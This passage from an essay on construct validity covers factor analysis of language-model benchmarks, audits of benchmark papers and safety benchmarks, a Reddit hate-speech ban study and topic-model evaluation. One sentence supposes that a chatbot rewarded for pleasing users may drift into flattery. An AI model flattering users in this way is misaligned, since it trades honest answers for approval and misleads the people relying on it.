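| Two closely related constructs | 0.95 | 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.22 is good evidence that the tests measure different things. A correlation of 0.68 is much weaker evidence because it is so close to 0.72. With scores from 30 language models, a measured correlation of 0.72 has a 95 percent error bar from about 0.49 to 0.86, and narrowing it enough to exclude 0.68 would take roughly 760 models. Researchers can therefore hardly use the tests to distinguish two supposed abilities that are this closely related.

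In practice, researchers don't know the loadings in advance either. A correlation of 0.68 could also come from a single construct with loadings of 0.9 and 0.76. Adding a third test of the same construct solves this problem. If its loading is 0.7, the three correlations should be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the researcher can work backwards from them:

λ₁² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81, so λ₁ = 0.9

With many tests, a program searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. The result still depends on the tests' errors being unrelated. If two tests use the same awkward answer format, models that mishandle it will lose points on both, and the correlation between the tests will be higher than the construct alone would produce.

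Cronbach and Meehl suggested a rougher calculation for cases where nobody has a good measure of the construct. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variance in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on practical problems that need some invention, perhaps 0.60², or 36 percent, or more is due to creativity. The share due to creativity is then between 36 and 84 percent, which is a wide range but more informative than calling the test "validated".

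### Looking for abilities in 4,395 models

Kearns applied factor models to language-model benchmarks. If the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to infer a separate mathematical ability.

Earlier studies had found that scores on almost all benchmarks correlate with one another. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and reported that a general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", accounted for about two thirds of the variance in scores. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, since models with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better on most benchmarks.

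To test this, Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and compared ordinary factor models with a "structured capabilities model", in which each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size. Kearns also transformed the scores. Accuracy can't rise above 100 percent and seldom falls below what guessing achieves, so it levels off at both ends. If b is a model's accuracy on a task and c is the accuracy of guessing, the core of the transformation is

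y = ln[(b − c) / (1 − b)]

On a task with two options, where c is 0.5, a rise from 70 to 75 percent adds 0.41 to y and a rise from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.81. The transformation gives more weight to gains near 100 percent, where they are harder to make.

With raw scores and no information about size, one factor dominated. In the structured model, two factors were about equally important:

| Analysis | Largest factor's share of the common variance | Second largest |
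|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41% | 36% |

Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion caused by ignoring size. The middle row counts against this, because the dominant factor had already split in two when Kearns transformed the scores, before size came into the analysis. Also, if size were the reason that scores on the tasks correlate, removing its effect should have left them nearly unrelated, but the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The number of parameters leaves out how much text a model trained on, so a better measure of scale might have lowered the correlation further.

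A correlation with size wouldn't make a general ability unreal anyway. Children's vocabulary grows with age, and vocabulary is still something they have.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict performance on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80 percent of scores and used it to predict the highest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't separate out measurement error, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The structured model beat the rival on 12 tasks, but Kearns reports that the difference between their average errors isn't significant (p = 0.64). That test doesn't account for both methods being applied to the same tasks. A more sensitive comparison, task by task, gives a p-value of about 0.18, which still isn't significant.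 About 70 percent of the average gain comes from a single task, in which a language model reads what a person did during a day and works out when they could have done something else.

The abilities are also hard to interpret. The program grouped related tasks, and Kearns then looked for what each group had in common, such as simple counting, common sense and sarcasm, or keeping track of several steps. These are reasonable guesses, but Kearns didn't predict the groups in advance or compare the abilities with anything outside BIG-Bench Hard. The thesis shows how to measure convergent and discriminant validity, but it doesn't yet establish that language models have these particular abilities.

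Psychologists often fall short of this standard too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Tests made for people

One objection is that psychologists developed their constructs for people. Burden imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well for humans. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, even though dogs clearly have some intelligence. Language models may instead score too high, because they may have seen the test's answers in training.

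Some evidence supports this objection. Ilić and Gignac first tried to sort benchmark tasks by the abilities in a standard theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Kearns adds that language models are an odd population to draw conclusions about. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and new models replace old ones so quickly that a pattern found in one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

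These are good reasons not to assume that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person, but researchers can still check what it means. Political scientists have a similar problem when they compare countries. One study measured political participation by party membership in four countries, but by work on election campaigns in the United States, where party membership means something different. It changed the indicator to keep measuring the same construct. White and Arase also changed the indicator when they asked Gemma 4 whether sentences were grammatical instead of relying on the probabilities it assigned to the sentences, and it scored much higher.

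### When prediction is enough

An engineer might object that none of this matters if the system works. Cronbach and Meehl would partly agree, since the employer in their blocks example needs no theory of what the blocks measure. If a company wants to sort its own customers' reviews, tests a system on a random sample of them, and accepts its own staff's labels as the right answers, then accuracy on that sample is nearly all it needs to know, as long as it repeats the test when the reviews change.

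The engineer still has to choose the right quantity to predict. The health programs predicted costs rather than medical need, and a company that rewards its chatbot for pleasing users may end up measuring flattery. Accurately predicting the wrong quantity can do more damage than predicting it poorly, because people trust accurate predictions more.

Prediction also becomes harder when the system has many uses. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor often has to say how someone will behave in a situation nobody has studied, and can only do so by reasoning from a general quality such as anxiety. Burden thinks the main purpose of evaluation is prediction, and concludes that researchers should measure underlying capabilities. A user might ask a language model to solve an equation in the form of a Latin poem. A company can't test every such combination beforehand, so it has to judge from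 the model's abilities in mathematics and Latin, and it needs tests that measure each.

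## How many language-model benchmarks meet that standard?

Nobody can give an exact number, because a test can be valid for one claim and not for another. But researchers have looked for evidence of validity in hundreds of papers that introduce language-model benchmarks, and nearly every paper fell short in at least one way.

### Better tests or narrower claims?

By 2021, models had passed the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, yet researchers could still find simple sentences that defeated them. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for a sound benchmark:

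- A system with a clearly higher score should really be better at the task.
- The labels should be correct, and the test should allow for items that reasonable people label differently.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- The test should expose harmful social biases instead of rewarding them.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

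Their example of reasonable disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. As with part-of-speech tags, a system can outscore individual annotators on such items by learning to predict the majority's label.

The size criterion gets harder to meet as systems improve. A rise from 98 to 98.1 percent removes a twentieth of the errors, just as a rise from 80 to 81 percent does. Bowman and Dahl thought detecting the smaller rise would take a hundred times as many items. Ten times as many is more realistic if disagreements between systems become rarer in proportion to their errors, but even that is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Many tests have since stopped distinguishing the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 study that found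 the leading models' scores tightly bunched on 29 of 60 popular benchmarks.

Bowman and Dahl rejected the popular remedy of keeping only questions that an existing model gets wrong. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but have no wrong answers in common. On a test made of the ten questions the old model missed, the old model scores zero and the new one 100 percent, although they were equally accurate on the original 100.

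In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues objected to the goal of a general test. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. Like the museum, GLUE contains only what somebody chose to include, in its case nine tasks. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks for well-defined tasks, and other methods for studying systems that are supposed to be general.

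Both papers treat the problem as one of construct validity, and both want tests of clearly stated tasks. Bowman and Dahl also conceded that nobody can prove in general that a benchmark measures an abstract skill. The papers differ on whether better data can make broad tests valid. Raji and colleagues have the stronger argument for claims about general ability. Every test is a sample, and nobody can randomly sample everything people do with language the way a company can randomly sample its customers' reviews.

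### How 46,114 papers became 445

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined what benchmark makers report about validity. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then discarded papers that didn't seem to introduce a new benchmark for text or images, which left 522. It probably discarded some relevant papers too, since in a check on 50 papers it found eight of the nine that belonged in the review. A team of 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

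The reviewers divided each benchmark into a phenomenon (their word for the construct), a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, a typical problem might be: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, for $3 each. How much does the baker earn?" The phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, and the task is to answer such problems. The metric is exact match, so a model gets a point only if it answers 54. The claim is what the makers conclude from the scores, such as that one model reasons better than another.

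| Part | What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Phenomenon | The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Task | Models do complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Task | Some or all items come from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Metric | Exact match decides at least part of the score | 81.3% |
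| Metric | The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Claim | The paper compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Claim | The paper offers evidence of validity | 53.4% |

The 16 percent figure is more worrying than the shares for contested definitions and artificial tasks, because readers of the other papers have no way to tell whether a small lead is luck. A contested definition, such as one of "harmlessness", still shows readers what the score is supposed to cover, and an artificial task can still be a good test.

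The 53.4 percent figure is generous because it includes papers whose evidence was an argument, for example that a coding benchmark is valid because its problems resemble real programming work. Comparing benchmark results with results in a more realistic setting, such as doctors using a model with patients, would provide stronger evidence. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2 percent of papers made this kind of comparison, but their appendix lists only 23, or about 5 percent. The rest of the 31.2 percent seems to consist of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. That number is hard to reconcile with the finding that under 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

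### How far the reviewers agreed

Most papers had one main reviewer, but two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If a question has k possible answers, then

κ = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agreed no more often than if they had picked answers at random, and 1 means that they always agreed. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which is modest, and some of the most important questions did much worse:

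| Question | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper compare models with people? | 80% | 0.610 |
| Do the authors assess their benchmark's validity? | 54% | 0.305 |
| How realistic is the task? | 32% | 0.146 |
| Does the paper define the phenomenon? | 54% | 0.073 |

The last result undermines the figure of 78.2 percent. Two reviewers who ignored the papers and each answered "yes" at random 78 percent of the time would agree on about 66 percent of papers, but the real reviewers agreed on 54 percent. The sample is small enough for chance to explain the shortfall, but there is no sign that the reviewers shared an idea of what counts as a definition. Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for the question about statistics, but that question needs less judgement because it is easy to tell whether a paper reports error bars.

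### The checklist applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and tried them out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | It names basic arithmetic problems, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Slips in calculation also cost points |
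| Use representative items | The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The makers wrote new problems, so there are none |
| Prepare for contamination | It lacks a secret set of spare problems, and a marker to help developers keep the test out of training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | The makers report several runs, with standard deviations |
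| Analyse the errors | The makers didn't, though other researchers did later |
| Justify the test's validity | The makers compare it with earlier sets of problems, but don't explain how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

Some of these faults are easy to fix. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator, but other teams may not give theirs one, which makes scores hard to compare. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as (12 + 6) × 3, and having the scoring program calculate the result. A model that sets up the baker's problem correctly but multiplies badly would then get credit.

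They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support. They also cite an experiment in which models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because they had seen GSM8K in training. The checklist can identify a benchmark that lacks protection against contamination, but measuring how much contamination has affected the scores requires an experiment like this one.

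The same limit applies to the whole review, which counts what authors reported and doesn't test whether their scores are misleading. The makers of an inference test could define inference carefully, report error bars, and still miss that the word "not" predicts the answer. A paper that never mentions validity could introduce a good test. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

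Peer review doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's answers are correct. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks that independent reviewers had checked before publication. When experts re-examined 50 of the tasks, they changed the question, the official answer or both in 17.

### Do scores behave as their labels suggest?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested benchmarks directly by running 53 models on 56 of them. They later excluded eight benchmarks because of problems with the scores. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and looked for convergent and discriminant evidence by comparing the rankings of models within and between these groups.

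The rankings were often about as similar between the reasoning and knowledge groups as within them. This doesn't prove the two abilities are the same. Desai and colleagues point out that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could raise scores on every test and hide the differences. With only 53 models, it is also hard to distinguish closely related abilities.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked models quite differently. The tests may be poor, or the word "bias" may cover several things that aren't correlated. Desai and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, partly because benchmark makers rarely define these words precisely.

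The scoring method had a clearer effect. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label. When Desai and colleagues divided the tests only by whether a language model judged the answers, a shared label no longer predicted more similar rankings.

They also found that BBQ, a widely used test, may be wrongly labeled a bias benchmark. A typical question is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks; the average correlation was 0.15 higher (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report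 the accuracy, which is often the only bias result they give for a new model.

OR-Bench measures how often models refuse harmless requests. It ranks models more like other tests of the same behaviour do than like tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. It is one of the few benchmarks with this kind of evidence in its favour.

### Safety benchmarks and their auditors

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found gaps in what they cover. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. Most (166) rely mainly on pass rates, which count a rude joke and instructions for building a bomb equally. Only 36 grade the severity of harm, and 14 of those justify their scale.

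Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating this from real conversations:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In Yu and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05 percent of real requests and sexual content 5.93 percent. The formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content. (The paper reports the equivalent of 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its numbers.) Estimated exposure therefore differs by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points.

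Developers of safety benchmarks are better at disclosing doubts about their labels. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of these developers, cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94 percent of which included such disclosures. Developers often drop items on which annotators disagree too much. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it can remove the borderline requests that are hardest for a model to handle.

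Audits of benchmarks can also contain errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe several in their own check of five safety benchmarks. They had written a program that changed the style of the answer labels, to see whether this harmless edit would affect the scores. On two benchmarks, the scoring program never read the edited version, so the models would have looked perfectly stable. In another case, the program that extracted answers could read only 44 percent of a model's replies and marked the rest wrong. None of these faults would have been visible in the published numbers. The study tested only two small models, so it can't show how common such errors are.

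### Benchmarks designed with validity in mind

Some projects from 2026 consider validity from the start. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) follows the theory behind school examinations and claims only to report how models perform on its questions, not how competent they are in science. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the questions still have to cover the subject properly. *BenchBrowser* (2026) introduces a tool that helps check coverage. Users describe what they want a model to do, and the tool finds relevant items from many benchmarks so that users can see what the tests leave out.

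Developers who collect evidence may still get conflicting answers. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined whether benchmarks of economically useful work, such as coding and office tasks, measure anything beyond a general skill at tests. The correlations between scores on one leaderboard suggested that they don't, but a test of how well separate abilities predict scores left out of the analysis suggested that they do. The paper therefore recommends that anyone who calls a benchmark valid name the test behind the claim.

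## How do scholars who study people through text test their models?

A sociologist who asks whether hatred on a website fell after its rules changed has no gold standard to check the answer against, because finding the answer is the purpose of the research. *How We Do Things With Words* (Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues, 2020) explains how scholars from several disciplines deal with this. According to the paper, most work in computational linguistics automates a task that people do slowly, such as tagging words or filtering spam, and judges systems by their accuracy, while scholars in history, literature and the social sciences more often want to describe something about a society or explain how it came about.

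This difference affects which errors matter. In one collection of tweets that experts had labelled for sexism, one of the strongest signs of a sexist tweet was the name of an Australian television show, because people often posted sexist remarks about its contestants. A moderation filter could use that clue and work well as long as the show was on air. A researcher who used the same filter to find out whether sexism was growing would partly be measuring the show's popularity.

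Nguyen and colleagues also advise researchers to check their question with people who know the subject before testing the model. If a historian replies "we already think we know that", even a perfect classifier may add little. A question is more promising if two schools of thought would predict different answers.

A concept like hate speech has several reasonable definitions. When there is no objective way to decide the correct label, Nguyen and colleagues consider accuracy better evidence of reliability than of validity. They therefore recommend other checks, and illustrate the whole process with a study that one of them had worked on.

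### What happened after Reddit closed two forums

In June 2015, the discussion site Reddit began closing forums under new rules against harassment. This could have reduced hateful talk or driven it into the site's other forums. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed the members of two closed forums. One, fatpeoplehate, ridiculed overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers. The other was smaller and devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans.

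The researchers took their definition of hate speech from a manual of the European Court of Human Rights. The definition covers expression that spreads or justifies racial hatred and "other forms of hatred based on intolerance", but doesn't mention body size. They argued that the manual's list of groups was open-ended and that fatpeoplehate attacked fat people as a group. Someone who rejects that argument could accept the study's figures for this forum and still deny that they measure hate speech. In Adcock and Collier's scheme, this would be a dispute about the definition, which more data can't resolve.

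No program could apply the Court's definition directly to hundreds of millions of posts, so the researchers looked for words that were typical of the two forums. Simple comparisons with other posts work badly. Subtracting one frequency from another favours very common words like "the", while dividing one by the other favours words that hardly anyone uses. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used a statistical method that balances the two, compared each forum with a random sample of Reddit posts, and kept the 100 most distinctive words for each. (Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a comparison with similar forums, which would have left out words that hateful forums have in common.)

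Most of the 200 words were poor signs of hatred. Every community has its own vocabulary, so the lists included the forums' own names, in-jokes, and words like "IQ" and "welfare", which are common in racist arguments but have many other uses. Two researchers read ten random uses of each word from across Reddit and judged whether it usually expressed hate speech under the Court's definition. A third broke ties. The first two agreed well, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89. Only 18 words for fatpeoplehate and 23 for the racist forum remained.

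To separate the effect of the ban from trends across the site, the researchers needed similar people who had not lost a forum. They couldn't choose forums with a lot of hate speech, because their word lists came from the banned forums and the choice would have been circular. Instead, they took the 200 other forums where members of the banned forums were most likely to post. They matched each member with a user of those forums whose account was about as old, who had posted about as often, and whose comments had earned a similar score from other users. They could then calculate

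effect of the ban = (change among members) − (change among matched users)

The table shows how much more often members used the listed words than matched users did, as a share of all the words they wrote.

| Forum and word list | Gap before the ban | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| fatpeoplehate, 18 filtered words | 0.13% | 0.01% | −91% |
| fatpeoplehate, all 100 words | 0.70% | 0.13% | −82% |
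| Racist forum, 23 filtered words | 0.40% | 0.08% | −81% |
| Racist forum, all 100 words | 1.17% | 0.48% | −59% |

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also pretended many times that Reddit had closed a random pair of the similar forums, and recalculated the effect each time. About 3 percent of these imaginary bans produced as large a drop as the real ban on fatpeoplehate, and 1 percent or fewer matched the drop for the racist forum, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

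Part of the drop was bound to happen, because the figures from before the ban include what members wrote in the two banned forums. It is more informative to check whether they went on writing that way elsewhere. The researchers found 1,201 forums where former members of fatpeoplehate at least doubled their posting after the ban, and 275 where former members of the racist forum did. In these forums, neither the newcomers nor the existing members used the listed words significantly more than before.

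This is good evidence that the listed words didn't spread to other parts of Reddit, but former members could have expressed the same hatred using words that weren't on the list. Suppose they wrote 1,000 hateful posts a day before the ban, and the word list caught 600 of them. Afterwards they write 500 a day, but many have switched to new code words, so the list catches only 100. The measured drop is 83 percent, while the real drop is 50 percent. Comparing them with matched users wouldn't reveal the problem, because the matched users had less reason to change their vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest checking for it by closely reading a smaller set of posts. They also ask whether the method can distinguish hate speech from discussion of hate speech.

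Chandrasekharan and colleagues also couldn't follow people who left Reddit. About 21 percent of fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting there, twice the share among matched users, and 1,536 of its usernames also appeared on Voat, a rival site where similar forums had formed. The researchers conclude that the ban worked for Reddit, but concede it probably didn't make the internet any less hateful.

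### Reading across the range of scores

The researchers on the Reddit study read examples before they settled on their word lists. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers read again after the model has scored the texts, taking a sample from the full range of scores. Suppose a program gives a million posts a hatefulness score from 0 to 1, and 900,000 of them score below 0.2. A random sample of 200 would contain about 180 of these posts and perhaps only a handful near the top. A researcher who instead draws 40 posts from each fifth of the scale can check whether posts at 0.9 are more hateful than posts at 0.5, and whether the lowest group contains abuse that the program missed.

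The researcher compares these posts with the definition as well as with the annotators' labels. If the program gives high scores to posts in which people quote abuse they have received, the instructions to annotators may need changing, or the program may need more examples of such posts. Sometimes the definition itself is unclear. Nguyen and colleagues say that this check is rare in computational linguistics. But someone who knows that a post scored 0.9 may find hatred in it for that reason, so it would be safer to hide the scores from the person reading the posts.

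Literary scholars also use close reading to make discoveries. Andrew Piper moved back and forth between a model of 450 novels in three languages and the novels themselves, using each to understand the other better, and identified a "conversional" type of novel that literary history had not recognised. Long and So, who studied what defines the English haiku, describe a classifier's errors as "opportunities for interpretation". When a program misclassifies a poem as a haiku, its accuracy falls, but that poem may interest a critic more than those the program classified correctly.

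Nguyen and colleagues list several other checks. Researchers can compare their results with an outside measure such as an opinion poll. They can plant a known pattern in artificial data and see whether the method finds it, which shows what the method can detect under ideal conditions. They can also give experts a realistic task and check whether the model helps them do it.

### When a low score is good enough

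Keyphrase extraction systems, which pick out short phrases describing what a document is about, can score poorly on a benchmark and still be useful for a realistic task. In a 2010 competition, even the best systems had an F1 below 0.3, partly because an answer counted only if it exactly matched a phrase that human annotators had chosen. A system that returned "emissions trading scheme" when the annotators had chosen "emissions trading" would get no credit. Either phrase would be good enough for a historian who wants an overview of 10,000 documents.

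Scholars in the humanities routinely use such programs for this purpose, despite the low scores. This suggests that the programs are useful, but a test comparing people who work with and without them would be stronger evidence.

The developers of a search tool for the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which reports on international climate talks, tested it with its intended users. The tool lets people search for who spoke, on what issue, and whether they supported or opposed it. Standard language-processing software needed some changes to process these reports, because "he" or "she" can refer to a country. The developers first made the usual comparison between the tool's output and human annotations, then interviewed three experts for over an hour each. Two had published research on the reports, and the third worked for the organisation that produces them.

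Each expert saw the same demonstration, then thought of questions about the negotiations and used the tool to look for answers. The developers recorded the sessions and looked for signs that the experts were getting an overview of the material or learning something new. This produced findings that could not have come from an F1 score. Because the tool didn't rely on a fixed list of speakers, it found statements by groups concerned with gender or indigenous peoples, on which the experts had no data. It was weaker on phrases such as "express concern", where the speaker's attitude is in the noun rather than the verb.

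The developers admit several weaknesses. Study participants often guess what the researchers hope to find and try to help. To reduce this bias, the developers relied on spontaneous comments instead of asking for opinions, but they weren't sure this worked. Suitable experts were hard to find, and each interview took a lot of time. The developers also didn't measure how many tasks people could complete with the tool or how long the tasks took. Three interviews can reveal faults and unexpected uses, but they can't show that the tool is better than an ordinary keyword search.

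### Topics that people can recognise

In the study of topic models, tests with people contradicted the standard score. A topic model searches a collection of documents, without any labels, for groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic gives every word a probability, and each document is a mixture of topics:

P(word in document) = sum over topics of P(word in topic) × P(topic in document)

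Suppose a speech is 70 percent about one topic and 30 percent about another. If "patient" has a probability of 0.02 in the first topic and 0.001 in the second, its probability in the speech is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143. The model learns topics without labels, so a researcher names each one by looking at its most probable words. If those words are "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient", the researcher might call the topic healthcare.

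Developers used to judge these models by held-out likelihood, which is higher when a model gives high probabilities to the words in documents it hasn't seen. That is a sensible test of prediction, but social scientists want topics they can interpret and rarely want to predict the words in a speech.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured whether a model's topics make sense to people. They showed people a topic's five most probable words mixed with an "intruder", a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked them to pick out the intruder. Most people can pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" because the other words are all animals. If a topic makes no sense, people can only guess, and one in six will be right. For one topic mostly about politics, seven out of eight people chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's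 own words.

In another test, people saw a document's title and opening sentences alongside four topics, and had to choose the topic that didn't belong. The model had ranked the other three highest for that document. Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three kinds of model, using newspaper articles and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model usually had the best held-out likelihood but did worst on the tests with people. The older latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) usually did best at finding topics whose words went together.

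The gains in likelihood were small. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the geometric mean probability of unseen words was about 4 percent higher under the correlated model than under LDA. Developers who chose the correlated model for its higher likelihood would have got slightly better predictions and topics that were harder to understand. But the intruder test may have been unfair to this model, which is designed to find related topics. As Chang and colleagues point out, the intruder could come from a closely related topic, and would then be harder to spot even if both topics made sense.

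Developers then looked for a score that would agree with people but wouldn't require hiring any. They settled on automated coherence, which checks whether a topic's top words often occur near one another in a large collection of text. The usual version, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), gives each pair of words a score:

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

Suppose two words each appear in 1 percent of ten-word stretches of text and appear together in 0.1 percent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01 percent, so they occur together ten times as often as expected, and their NPMI is 1/3. The score is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that only appear together. A 2014 study found that such scores agreed reasonably well with human judgements of the topic models then in use.

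Newer neural models scored higher, and their developers took this as progress. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics and found that none had systematically tested the claim with people. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 people per topic because they calculated that Chang and colleagues' eight were too few.

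By NPMI, one neural model, D-VAE, was the clear winner and LDA came second. People disagreed. D-VAE did better than LDA on the intruder test, but LDA did better when people rated topics from 1 to 3. Some topics from the *New York Times* show how far apart the measures could be:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
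| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new york, officials, county | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI favours specialised words that seldom appear apart, such as the abbreviations in the first topic. People said they knew most of the words in over 90 percent of cases for LDA, but only 70 percent for D-VAE. To find out how misleading this could be, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of rival models. Even with the best automated scores, about a fifth of the significant differences did not match a meaningful difference in the human scores. For many versions of the automated scores, a third or more did not.

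The second topic in the table also shows a limit of the human tests. Its words, including "bedroom" and "taxes", come from property advertisements, and a historian who knew the newspaper would probably recognise them. They look unrelated to someone who sees only a list, and few people found the intruder. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that tests should reflect the needs of people who know the collection and have a question about it.

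### Testing topics by using them

Suppose researchers want to know whether money from drug companies leads politicians to talk more about healthcare. They need the model's topic to mean healthcare and not, say, medical research. They also need the model to assign that topic to the right speeches, which a test based only on the topic's top words can't show.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on this kind of use. A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and names the topic. They then rate how well each of seven other documents fits that name, and rank those documents. The model does well if it ranks them in much the same order. For a topic whose keywords included "consumer", "credit" and "employee", people wrote names such as "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Individual Protection Laws". These names overlap but would lead to different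 conclusions in a study of employment.

The test compared LDA with two newer methods on Wikipedia articles and summaries of American bills. LDA, published in 2003, did at least as well as the newer methods, although years of rising coherence scores had given the impression that newer methods were better. The researchers could only afford to test eight of each model's 50 topics. People also agreed much less about the bills than about Wikipedia. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.31 and 0.37 when people rated how well the bills fitted the topics, compared with 0.71 for LDA's Wikipedia topics.

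The same study had language models follow the instructions in place of people. It found the best models statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator and recommended them as substitutes. With so few topics, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Matching a typical annotator is also a low standard for the bills, on which the annotators often disagreed.

Another study suggests that researchers should test a language model separately for each use before trusting it. In *When Lexical Change Misleads*, Karakkaparambil James (2026) looked at topics that change over time, as when "desktop" and "software" give way to "smartphone" and "app" but the subject is still digital technology. Three people rated 120 such topics from two models and three collections on how coherent each was over time and how similar its early and late themes were. GPT-5.5 also judged the similarity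 of the themes.

| Model and collection | Automated coherence and people's coherence ratings | GPT-5.5 and people's similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CoNTM, *New York Times* | −0.26 | 0.61 |
| CoNTM, computer science bibliography | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| CoNTM, scientific preprints | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DLDA, *New York Times* | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| DLDA, computer science bibliography | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| DLDA, scientific preprints | 0.01 | −0.19 |

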